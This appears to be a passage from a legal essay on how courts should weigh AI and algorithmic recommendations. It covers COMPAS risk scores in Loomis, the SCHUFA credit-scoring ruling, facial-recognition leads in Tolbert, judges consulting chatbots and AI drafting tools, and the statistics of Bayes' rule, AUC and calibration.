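- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring and updating.
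- Its developers intended it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges give the score the right weight, and researchers have since tested this expectation in experiments. The trial judge in Loomis's case had not received the five cautions, but the court was satisfied because he had seen the warning in the report and said the score had not mattered.

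### Why independent support is not enough

The limits are hard to reconcile with the uses that the court approved. A judge may use COMPAS to help identify low-risk offenders who can avoid prison, and to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. If the judge concludes that an offender on the border between probation and prison cannot be supervised safely, the offender goes to prison. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly argued in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make an offender much less likely to avoid prison, whatever the court says about determinative factors.

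"Determinative" could mean that the score was enough by itself to decide the sentence. The undecided judge has then done nothing wrong, because she needed the other factors too. It could also mean that the score changed the sentence, in which case she has broken the rule. The court did not choose between these meanings. It relied partly on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score, which suggests the second meaning, but it also emphasized that other factors supported the sentence, which is more relevant to the first.

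In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to settle the matter by saying that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She used dictionary definitions, under which relying on something means depending on it, and considering it means observing, contemplating or weighing it. But the undecided judge both weighed the score and depended on it.

The requirement of independent support does not solve this problem either, because sentencing judges have a lot of discretion. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 and a half years, and many shorter sentences would have been defensible. In the example with ten factors, five factors other than the score pointed to prison, so the judge could honestly meet the requirement by listing them, even though she would have chosen probation without the score.

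In Loomis's case, some of the support was not very independent. According to the developer's guide, COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history. His form listed 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. When the trial judge said that the score reinforced his view of Loomis's history, he was partly counting that history again. The Indiana Supreme Court had rejected a similar objection, reasoning that sentencing evidence often repeats itself. That is true, but a judge who doesn't notice the repetition may become more confident than the evidence justifies.

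The trial judge's assurance deserves some weight, since nobody was better placed to know his reasons. But he gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. If he was right, the case is a poor guide to scores that do affect sentences, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of a COMPAS score that it found he had given "little or no weight".

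### The secret formula

COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check how the tool had turned his answers into scores.

The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. He had also seen the same report as the judge. This distinguished his case from *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defense never saw.

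A defendant who sees only the answers can catch a clerical error that might have raised the score, but cannot tell whether the formula gives a correct answer far too much weight. The parties in *Loomis* disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed the formula counted it as a cause of crime, while the state said the tool only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, without establishing which side was right.

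Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, thought the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but her colleagues refused it. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. That would at least give an appeal court something to review, though a judge can't say much about a formula she isn't allowed to see.

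Secrecy is easier to excuse if the score has only a minor role, because the defendant then loses less by being unable to examine it. If scores matter more in practice than judges acknowledge, the court's answer to the accuracy argument is weaker too.

### *SCHUFA* and strong reliance

The Court of Justice of the European Union took almost the opposite approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* ruling. It started from how much a score influences the people who receive it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose all the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only provided information and that its business partners made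 the decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had a good defense under a test of who formally made the decision, since the lender had refused the loan. A test of whether the score was the only basis for the decision might also have helped SCHUFA if bank staff looked at anything else.

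The court avoided both arguments by treating the calculation of the score as a decision. The calculation was fully automatic. It also had a significant effect on applicants, since banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low, according to the German court that referred the case. When a third party draws strongly on a score, the agency that produces it is making an automated decision.

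The main argument for this reading was that the alternative would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain to the applicant how it calculated her score. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information. A company could also avoid the rules by having one firm calculate the score and another sign off on the decision.

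Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include the right to have a person intervene, to state one's view and to challenge the decision. The person affected also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Under a 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. EU law therefore favors more disclosure when a score strongly influences a decision, whereas the court in *Loomis* accepted secrecy partly because the score supposedly had little influence.

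The *SCHUFA* ruling doesn't directly cover risk scores in criminal courts, because a separate EU directive governs the use of personal data in criminal justice. That directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so lawyers may well try to extend the ruling's reasoning to criminal cases. If the judges in a district jailed almost everyone labeled "high risk", a defendant could argue that the label was in effect the decision.

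Frequent agreement between judges and a risk tool would not prove that judges rely on it. Both use the criminal record, so they could agree in 95% of cases even if the judge never saw the score. Showing reliance would require knowing how judges rule when the score conflicts with the other evidence, or how they rule in similar cases without the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't face this difficulty, because strong reliance was a premise of the question it received. It also didn't say how far below "almost all cases" the influence could fall before the score stopped being a decision. A judge who usually reaches her own conclusion but lets a score decide one close case would probably not be drawing strongly on scores in the court's sense, even though the score is the reason the offender in that case is in prison.

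### *Tolbert* and the investigative lead

An AI recommendation can also be decisive before trial. In February 2024, a man shot Blake Story on a street in Cleveland, Ohio, and cameras recorded the attack. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals in *State v. Tolbert* (2025), detectives saw the gunman run back towards a building on East 152nd Street. Six days after the shooting, they watched a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building and go to a shop. They sent images from the shop's camera to a regional police intelligence center, which used Clearview AI, a facial-recognition system that searches photographs gathered from the internet. The center replied with the name Qeyeon Tolbert.

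The center's report warned that its results were "investigative leads", that detectives had to verify them independently, and that nobody should use them as evidence in court. The detective's search warrant application mentioned neither the warning nor the software. It said that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the center, and that he was on parole at Apartment 1 of the building. A judge approved the search, and officers found a pistol and a black Adidas outfit.

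In January 2025, the trial judge excluded everything found in the apartment, comparing the center to an anonymous informant. The appeal court reversed that ruling in September and sent the case back because the judge had not made the necessary findings. He had to decide whether the detective had deliberately or recklessly made a false statement and, if so, whether the rest of the application still justified the search, and also whether the detective had presented an important inference as fact. The trial court excluded the evidence again, and the state appealed again. In April 2026, while that appeal was pending, civil liberties and defense groups filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

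The requirement to remove a false statement from a warrant application and reassess the rest comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware*. It is a version of the test of whether the outcome would have been different. The test works better for warrants than at sentencing because the application is a fixed text, and the legal standard is whether that text shows a fair probability of finding evidence in a particular place. A court can cross out a paragraph and assess what remains without guessing at the first judge's state of mind.

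The ACLU and its allies argue that the match was the only link to Tolbert's apartment. Without it, the application showed only that an unidentified man had come and gone from a building with several apartments. The state answers that police had seen him use a door that led directly to Apartment 1. A police report dated the day after the application explains this, but the application itself did not. The application as the detective wrote it may therefore have depended on the match, though a better one might not have needed it.

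A decisive match may still be correct. The search returned at least eight possible photographs, of more than one person, and the center described Tolbert only as a likely match. But if he was on parole at the building detectives were already watching, that strongly supported the match, because a random lookalike would be very unlikely to live there. Tolbert's lawyers dispute whether the official records showed that address. The judge who issued the warrant could have considered all this if the detective had disclosed where the name came from.

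Police did not identify Tolbert without the software, according to court records described by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. His lawyer, Brian Fallon, complained in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* that the warrant application had not really disclosed the use of AI. Prosecutors said they would not present the match at trial, so the court did not hold a hearing on the software's reliability. Calling a match a lead avoids the tests for expert evidence without reducing the match's influence. If the case goes to trial with the evidence restored, jurors could see the pistol without hearing about the match that led to it.

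The facial-recognition match was less important in a Minnesota case, *State v. Archambault*. In 2020, a man stole a television from a clinic in Saint Paul. The software returned 20 booking photographs, and an analyst picked out Gerald Archambault. In 2024, a judge excluded the match because the software and the analyst's process did not reliably produce accurate results. But he let the prosecution continue because someone had independently given police Archambault's name, which was still a reason to suspect him.

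Independent confirmation has to come from something other than the face. The detectives in *Tolbert* compared the shop images with other photographs of him and treated this as verification. But the software selects people who look like the suspect, so even an innocent person it selects is likely to look like a match to a detective. A similar problem arises in a Washington, D.C., shooting case described in Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*. After software had suggested Marquis Foster, the victim picked him out of a photo lineup. The victim's choice adds some evidence if the victim remembered details that the camera missed, but it is weaker evidence than if police had found Foster by other means.

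Defendants can raise these points only if they know about the search. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled that prosecutors must disclose the use of facial recognition. They have to provide the software's name and performance figures, the databases searched, every version of the image submitted, and any other candidates the search returned, but not the source code. For a defendant like Tolbert, the list of other candidates may be more useful than the code because it shows who else the police could have investigated.

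### For reference only

Some court systems try to settle the question in advance by limiting AI to an advisory role. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions under which AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, its output may serve only as a reference, and the people who decide remain responsible for their rulings. Judges may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time.

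These rules clearly satisfy the signature test, and a judge who follows them will not treat the output as the sole basis for a ruling. How heavily judges rely on it in practice depends more on what happens when they disagree with it. The opinions allow courts to use AI output as a reference in supervising judges as well as in deciding cases, and they support software that warns when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. A judge who expects a supervisor to ask about such a warning has a reason to follow the recommendation even if she thinks it is wrong. The strength of that pressure would depend on what supervisors do with the warnings.

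Malaysian courts in the Borneo states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a sentencing tool in February 2020. It draws on past cases and initially covered drug possession and rape. Judges and magistrates can depart from its recommendations. Unlike the American tools, which predict what an offender will do, it recommends the sentence itself, so Indiana's distinction between the length of a sentence and how an offender serves it would not help here.

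In one of the first cases, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu sentenced a man to 12 months for drug possession, when the tool's recommendation was 10. The difference is good evidence that she did not simply copy the output, but the output may still have influenced her, because she might have chosen six months, or 18, if she had never seen it.

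## When judges consult AI themselves

The argument for admitting AI recommendations assumes that the parties can contest them. That assumption is weakest when a judge asks a chatbot about the case, because the litigants may never find out. Eric Loomis could not examine the COMPAS formula, but he saw his score and had a chance to argue about it.

### How common it is

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 38% of respondents had never used any of the 12 listed AI tools in their work, while 22% used one or more of them at least weekly. Legal research was by far the most common purpose, at 30%. Only five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions".

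Those last numbers may be too low. A judge who asks AI for a summary of the evidence might not count it as informing a decision, even though the summary affects what she then reads closely. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had already reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. The judges who replied may also differ from the many who did not.

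Some courts now buy AI tools for their judges. In a pilot program announced in March 2026, about half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County got access to Learned Hand, software that summarizes motions and drafts tentative rulings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the contract costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027. Judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it, but they don't have to tell the parties they used the software. The company's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, says courts in 10 states use it. Michigan's Supreme Court uses it to review requests for permission to appeal.

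California judges often publish a tentative ruling before a hearing. This gives the parties some protection, because the side that would lose can attack the reasoning without knowing who or what wrote it. But a lawyer who doesn't know the judge used AI cannot ask whether it received the whole case file or whether the judge's question was slanted.

### Clerks, experts and private research

If a judge finds a facial match by searching in chambers, rather than receiving it as an exhibit from a prosecutor, the parties may have no notice of it and nobody to cross-examine, and an appeal court may have no record to review. Draft Rule 707 would not help, because it covers only evidence that a party offers.

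American law already regulates other kinds of help that judges receive, and the rules depend on what the helper contributes. A judge who needs technical advice can appoint an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. The parties can argue about the appointment, and the expert must tell them the findings. Either side may also cross-examine the expert, so a builder's lawyer could question an expert who thinks a collapsed balcony had weak bolts.

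A law clerk's memo, by contrast, stays secret. This seems acceptable mainly because a clerk is supposed to work from the law and the case record, which the parties also have. The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, lets judges consult their staff. But judges must make reasonable efforts to avoid receiving facts from outside the record, and must still decide the case personally.

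The same code forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, including online. It makes an exception for judicial notice, in which a court accepts a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the day of the week a date fell on. Even then, a party can ask to be heard on whether the court should accept the fact.

A chatbot can do the work of a clerk or an expert, or carry out private research, depending on the question. The judge in the balcony case would be using it as a clerk if she asked it to summarize the briefs, but as an expert whom nobody can cross-examine if she asked whether the bolts were strong enough. A single answer can mix these roles. A chatbot summarizing the evidence about the bolts might add a figure for their strength from its training data or a web search, and the judge might assume that the figure came from the file.

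A careless clerk could make the same mistake, but the judge can ask the clerk where the figure came from and expect an honest account. A chatbot's explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. Clerks' mistakes also tend to affect only one judge's cases. If courts in 10 states use the same software, a flaw in how it reads a common type of contract could affect cases in all of them.

In practice, the two kinds of help overlap because clerks use AI too, so a judge can rely on a chatbot's answer without having consulted one. Two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, had to correct court filings in 2025 after lawyers noticed errors such as nonexistent cases and false quotations. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that the judges blamed AI use by a clerk and an intern.

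### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals openly debated the value of ChatGPT's answers. On a 98-degree afternoon in September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters freed the dog before Ross returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although prosecutors had not shown how hot the car was inside.

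The appeal depended on whether common knowledge could fill that gap. Two of the three judges held that it could not and reversed the conviction. They thought the car was probably in the shade, and an animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon looked fine.

Judge Deahl dissented. He asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long in that heat with the windows slightly down, and it answered with an unequivocal yes. He then gave it the facts of a 1970 case in which the same court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours in 25-degree cold, and its answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl thought both answers matched common sense and supported the 1970 reversal and Ross's conviction.

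The majority responded with its own experiment. In an earlier case, the court had held that jurors could not use common sense to conclude that a working ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT valued the car at $3,000 to $5,000. If that confident answer showed what a trier of fact may take for granted, the court had decided the earlier case wrongly. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*. It answered, as the court had, that this depended on things like mileage and condition.

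Each side had got a helpful answer by asking a different question. Deahl's question about Cinnamon also left out the shade and the officer's testimony. He had reason to omit the shade, since he believed the video showed very little, but the amount of shade was one of the judges' main disagreements. At a trial, Ross's lawyer could have asked an expert whether a tree or a breeze would have made a difference.

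Both sides doubted that ChatGPT was a good guide to what people commonly know. Deahl pointed out that it could correctly name the forty-first element of the periodic table, niobium, which few people could. He argued only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and that ChatGPT's answer was some evidence that this one was true. That is reasonable, but it gives limited support, because plenty of true facts about dogs are not common knowledge. And if the truth of this one was in doubt, the prosecution should have called a witness to prove it.

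The majority was more careful about its own online research. It cited a government web page suggesting that air under trees can be up to 25 degrees cooler than air above nearby asphalt, but declined to endorse the figure because "adversarial testing at trial could well have debunked" it. The same caution applies to ChatGPT's answers, because they entered the case on appeal, when neither side could call a witness to respond.

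Still, the judges published their questions and described the answers, so readers can see what they left out. Judge Howard, who agreed with the majority, praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT to think about the case without delegating the decision to it. He worried more about confidentiality. The court announces which judges will hear an appeal only a week before the argument, so a judge who uploads the briefs earlier to a tool that trains on them might reveal that she is on the panel.

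Deahl cited a 2024 concurrence by Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. One issue in the case was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom had asked chatbots about the landscaping question. He suggested that judges might use them alongside dictionaries to find the ordinary meaning of words.

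This is a better use of a language model than Deahl's, because models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and a word's ordinary meaning depends on how people use it. Judges also consult dictionaries without notifying anyone. But a dictionary only defines "landscaping". A chatbot's answer on whether *this trampoline* qualifies goes further by applying the word to the facts, which is an issue for the parties' lawyers to argue.

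### The duty to decide personally

Judges may take advice, but they must make the decision themselves. Courts enforced this duty long before chatbots existed. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Dario Milo (2026) recounts that in 1999, as a South African trainee lawyer, he wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, following the arbitrator's views and instructions. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's bill and complained that the arbitrator had delegated his job. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint, partly because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. The test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

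That test is hard to apply because courts seldom have direct evidence of how someone reached a decision. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a judge had to infer from footnotes how an arbitrator had reached his decision to dismiss a dispute for missed deadlines. All the cases and scholarship the arbitrator relied on in his own reasoning were invented, and the judge set the award aside. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI, Consistent with Global* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

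The side defending the award objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. The judge replied that a civil court needs proof only on a balance of probabilities (quoted in English in Sookman, 2026). He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The fake citations are strong evidence that the arbitrator did not check his sources, but weaker evidence that an AI made the decision, because he could have reached his own conclusion and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it. The judge also argued that the fake cases were central to the award and that a proper check might have changed the arbitrator's mind, which is a firmer basis for the ruling. The judge added that a minor use of AI, or an error on a less important point, might not justify setting a decision aside.

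When Colombia's Constitutional Court decided *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), it had before it a judge's exchange with ChatGPT. A mother had sued a health insurer on behalf of her autistic son over fees and the cost of getting him to therapy. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the health rights of autistic children. He copied the questions and answers into his reasons, according to a court bulletin carried by Mi Manizales del Alma (2024).

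The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It accepted that judges may use such tools, but not as a substitute for their own reasoning. It also ordered the body that administers Colombia's courts to send the ruling to all of them. The court could review the judge's use of ChatGPT because he was open about it, though printing an exchange with a chatbot doesn't prove that the exchange came after the decision.

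In *FJL v TGO* (July 2026), a judge of the High Court of South Africa discussed what would happen if a machine had decided the case. It concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge had ruled against him and ordered that the children stay at their school while he appealed. That ruling contained about a dozen faulty citations and quotations, including five references to a nonexistent case called "Lubbe v Volkswagon".

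The court made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe citation, but the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. Opperman's two colleagues chose not to discuss AI. Opperman wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this violated the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case. That statement is persuasive rather than binding because the outcome did not depend on it. All three judges left the order in place. Opperman did so after reconsidering it using real authorities.

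Her opinion quotes a much stricter ruling that India's Supreme Court had issued four weeks earlier. That ruling requires courts to set aside a decision if even "an iota" of hallucinated material entered into it, whether or not the material affected the result. This spares courts from reconstructing how a judge reasoned and gives judges a strong reason to check citations. It would also mean reopening cases that were decided correctly. In *FJL*, it could have left two children unsure about their school mid-year because of mistakes that did not change the outcome.

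### Finding out

The cases in Quebec, Colombia and South Africa all began with visible signs of AI use, such as a copied conversation or citations to sources that could not be found. A judge who adopts an accurate AI draft leaves no such signs. As AI tools make up fewer cases, courts will probably catch fewer judges who let AI decide, even if more of them do it.

The law makes other evidence hard to get. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis of *FJL* by the law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that judges' deliberations are confidential and that South African courts presume judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. The best evidence would be in the judge's drafts, which a litigant cannot see.

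Disclosure rules could solve part of this problem, but official guidance conflicts. Judges in England generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment, and under New Zealand's guidance they need not disclose using a chatbot. By contrast, under non-binding guidelines that a Council of Europe body issued in December 2025, parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling involved AI assistance. Webber Wentzel knew of no binding rule anywhere that requires a judge to disclose AI use, although South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made.

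T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued Nevada family court judge Mari Parlade, claiming that the judge had relied "wholly" on AI in ruling on his case. In August 2026, a federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* because judges have immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function. Berman also notes that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

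The court decided only that Phillips could not sue the judge over her alleged use of AI. It did not decide whether she had used it, or whether a judge may lawfully let AI decide a case. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains, drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, that a litigant can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint.

An appeal is a better remedy for mistakes of law than for mistakes of fact. A higher court can correct legal reasoning without knowing who wrote it, but it defers to trial judges on the facts, partly because they saw the witnesses. If a chatbot decided from a transcript that a witness was lying, the appeal court would have no reason to defer to that finding, but it would not know to look at it more closely.

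### When the judge reads a draft first

A judge who intends to decide for herself may still be influenced by a draft. Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, raised this objection to the Learned Hand pilot, telling the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling "greatly influences" a judge who reads it before taking a position. A county judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said the draft becomes a reference point even for a judge who rejects it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

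The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with analysis and drafting without replacing the judge's independent role. But Hochman had said that clerks' drafts influence judges too. The reply shows that courts have long accepted this kind of influence, but not that it is harmless.

Critics need to explain why an AI draft would be worse than a clerk's. One possible reason is that a clerk can tell the judge that the case was close and which argument nearly changed the outcome. Another is that a judge may find it harder to notice a weak step in an argument that sounds like her own, and Learned Hand uses samples of a judge's writing to imitate her style.

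The software also has advantages over an overworked clerk. Klapper says it checks every sentence of a draft against its sources and provides links so that judges can verify them. This should catch an invented case, but not the omission of a relevant one. Speed is another advantage. Klapper, a former clerk, remembers cases waiting nearly a year because he could not find five free hours to read the motions. Without an AI draft, a judge with no clerk may have to rush a decision or delay it for a long time.

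Judges can avoid much of the problem by deciding before they see a draft. Three judges who use AI, including Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu that they work this way. But Rodriguez also uses AI earlier, to prepare timelines and sometimes to look for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. He said that in an age discrimination case he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. If it missed a remark on page 300 of a deposition, he might reach his own decision without knowing about it. The plaintiff's lawyer would probably have quoted the remark in her brief, which is a good reason for judges to keep reading the briefs themselves.

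## How much weight a recommendation deserves

After a judge has openly received an AI recommendation and heard both parties on it, she still has to decide how far it should change her mind. The correct method takes only a little arithmetic, but the numbers she needs may not have been measured, and the recommendation may rest on facts she has already considered.

### Bayes' rule

Take an invented risk assessment tool. Of the people it scores, 20% go on to reoffend, which is the base rate. The tool flags 60% of future reoffenders as "high risk" (its sensitivity), but also 25% of the people who will not reoffend (its false-positive rate). For 1,000 people, the results look like this:

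| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "high risk" | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 600 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 320 flagged people, 120 (37.5%) reoffend. The flag nearly doubles the estimated risk, but most flagged people do not reoffend. A judge who heard only that the tool flags 60% of reoffenders might wrongly conclude that a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending.

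Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% risk is therefore odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the output is if the proposition is true than if it is false, which here is 60%/25%, or 2.4. The rule multiplies the two:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6

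Odds of 0.6 correspond to a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would not change the judge's estimate, so the recommendation would deserve no weight.

The probability that a suspect is guilty before the recommendation is considered matters as much as the likelihood ratio. Suppose facial-recognition software always recognizes the culprit and wrongly matches only one innocent person in 10,000, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If police search a database of a million people with no other evidence, they should expect about 100 false matches and at most one true match. The same match would make a far stronger case against one of 20 people who had access to the building where the crime took place.

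Few judges will do this sum in court. It is still useful as a standard for how much a recommendation should move them.

### Counting the same record twice

Now suppose the judge reads the file first, and the defendant's criminal record raises her estimate from 20% to 30%. She then sees the flag and applies the full ratio of 2.4. Her odds go from about 0.43 to 1.03, and her estimate rises to about 51%, so she now thinks he is more likely than not to reoffend.

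If the tool calculates the flag entirely from the criminal record, she has counted the record twice. The ratio she needs compares how often the tool flags reoffenders *with this record* to how often it flags other people with this record. The same record always produces the same flag, so both rates are 100% and the ratio is 1. If she read the record correctly, her estimate should stay at 30%.

She might doubt her reading of the record, since the tool's formula may draw on thousands of cases. She could then replace her estimate with the tool's 37.5%. Reaching 51% would make sense only if the flag and her reading of the record were independent evidence, which they are not.

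Most real tools also use other facts, such as age or employment, so the overlap is partial, and the recommendation adds only the information that the other evidence lacks. Suppose that, among people with records like this defendant's, the tool flags 80% of those who reoffend and 64% of those who don't. The ratio is then 1.25, and a flag should raise her estimate from 30% to about 35%.

A judge is unlikely to find that 1.25 anywhere, because a validation study may report how a tool performs overall but not among people whose files resemble the one on her desk. She could avoid the problem by starting with the tool's estimate and asking what she knows that the tool did not take into account. But then she would see the score before forming her own view, which makes it harder to keep her assessment independent. The easiest way to weigh a score correctly may therefore conflict with another premise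 of the argument for admission.

Dutch probation officers use OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from 13 facts, including past convictions for violence. They see its score just before giving their own assessment. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, 2026) cites a university study which found that the score and criminal history had the most influence on that assessment. Officers who give full weight to both the score and the history will count past violence twice. A judge who then reads the history, the score and the officer's assessment could count it again.

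### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The invented tool is right about 720 of the 1,000 people, so it is 72% accurate. A rule that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate but useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, predicting that nobody will is right more than 95% of the time.

Researchers therefore prefer the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the invented flag has an AUC of 0.675.

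That is fairly typical of real tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies covering nearly 600,000 people. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. For the LSI-R, the tool in *Malenchik*, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

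The evidence behind these figures varies in quality. Small studies and those involving a tool's developers typically reported higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias, often because researchers could see new offenses only if they happened in the same state. Only one of the 16 covered COMPAS. The review found no eligible validation study of the Indiana Risk Assessment System.

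A good AUC also doesn't establish how likely a "high risk" person is to reoffend, because it depends only on how the tool ranks people. Halving every probability the tool produced would leave its AUC unchanged. Fazel and colleagues explain that the actual reoffending rate in a "high risk" group could be 30% or 70%, and the AUC alone would not show which.

A risk tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Of 100 people it gives a 20% risk of reoffending, about 20 should reoffend. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offenders. In one study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, but the margin of error included perfect calibration.

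One likely reason researchers neglect calibration is that they can calculate an AUC from any ranking, including a simple points total, but can check calibration only if the tool gives a probability. Calibration also depends on local reoffending rates, so researchers need to check it again in each new place. And according to Fazel and colleagues, many government agencies that fund validation studies commission a tool's own developers to do them.

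A judge who sees only a label needs the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the cut-off for that label. Most of the studies did not report these either. The AUC cannot replace them. A flag that marked 40% of reoffenders and 5% of other people would have the same AUC as the original flag, 0.675, but its likelihood ratio would be 8. It would raise a 20% risk to 67%, whereas the original flag would raise it to 37.5%.

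The judge's task is easier if she sees a well-calibrated probability. That number already includes the base rate, so she should not adjust it again for how common reoffending is in general.

### From a group to one person

The court in *Loomis* cautioned that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. This is true, but the score is still relevant to an individual. If a judge knows only that a man is one of the 320 flagged people in the table, 37.5% is a sensible estimate of his risk. Her own belief that people with steady jobs tend to stay out of trouble is also based on other people's behavior.

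If 120 of 320 flagged people reoffend, the group's rate is 37.5%, but that rate can't show whether a particular flagged man will reoffend. He also belongs to more than one group. If he is 55 and only 20% of flagged people over 50 reoffend, the 20% figure is more informative, provided it comes from enough people. Narrower groups resemble him more closely but contain fewer people, so their reoffending rates are less certain.

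A tool can be accurate on average but wrong for groups of people a judge could easily identify. Fazel and colleagues cite research showing that the PCRA, which US federal probation officers use, was poorly calibrated for women and for younger and older people. OxRec's original formula included severe mental illness, but the developers had no Dutch data on this, so the Dutch version calculates everyone's risk as if they had none. According to the Inspectorate, it therefore underestimates the risk for people with psychosis.

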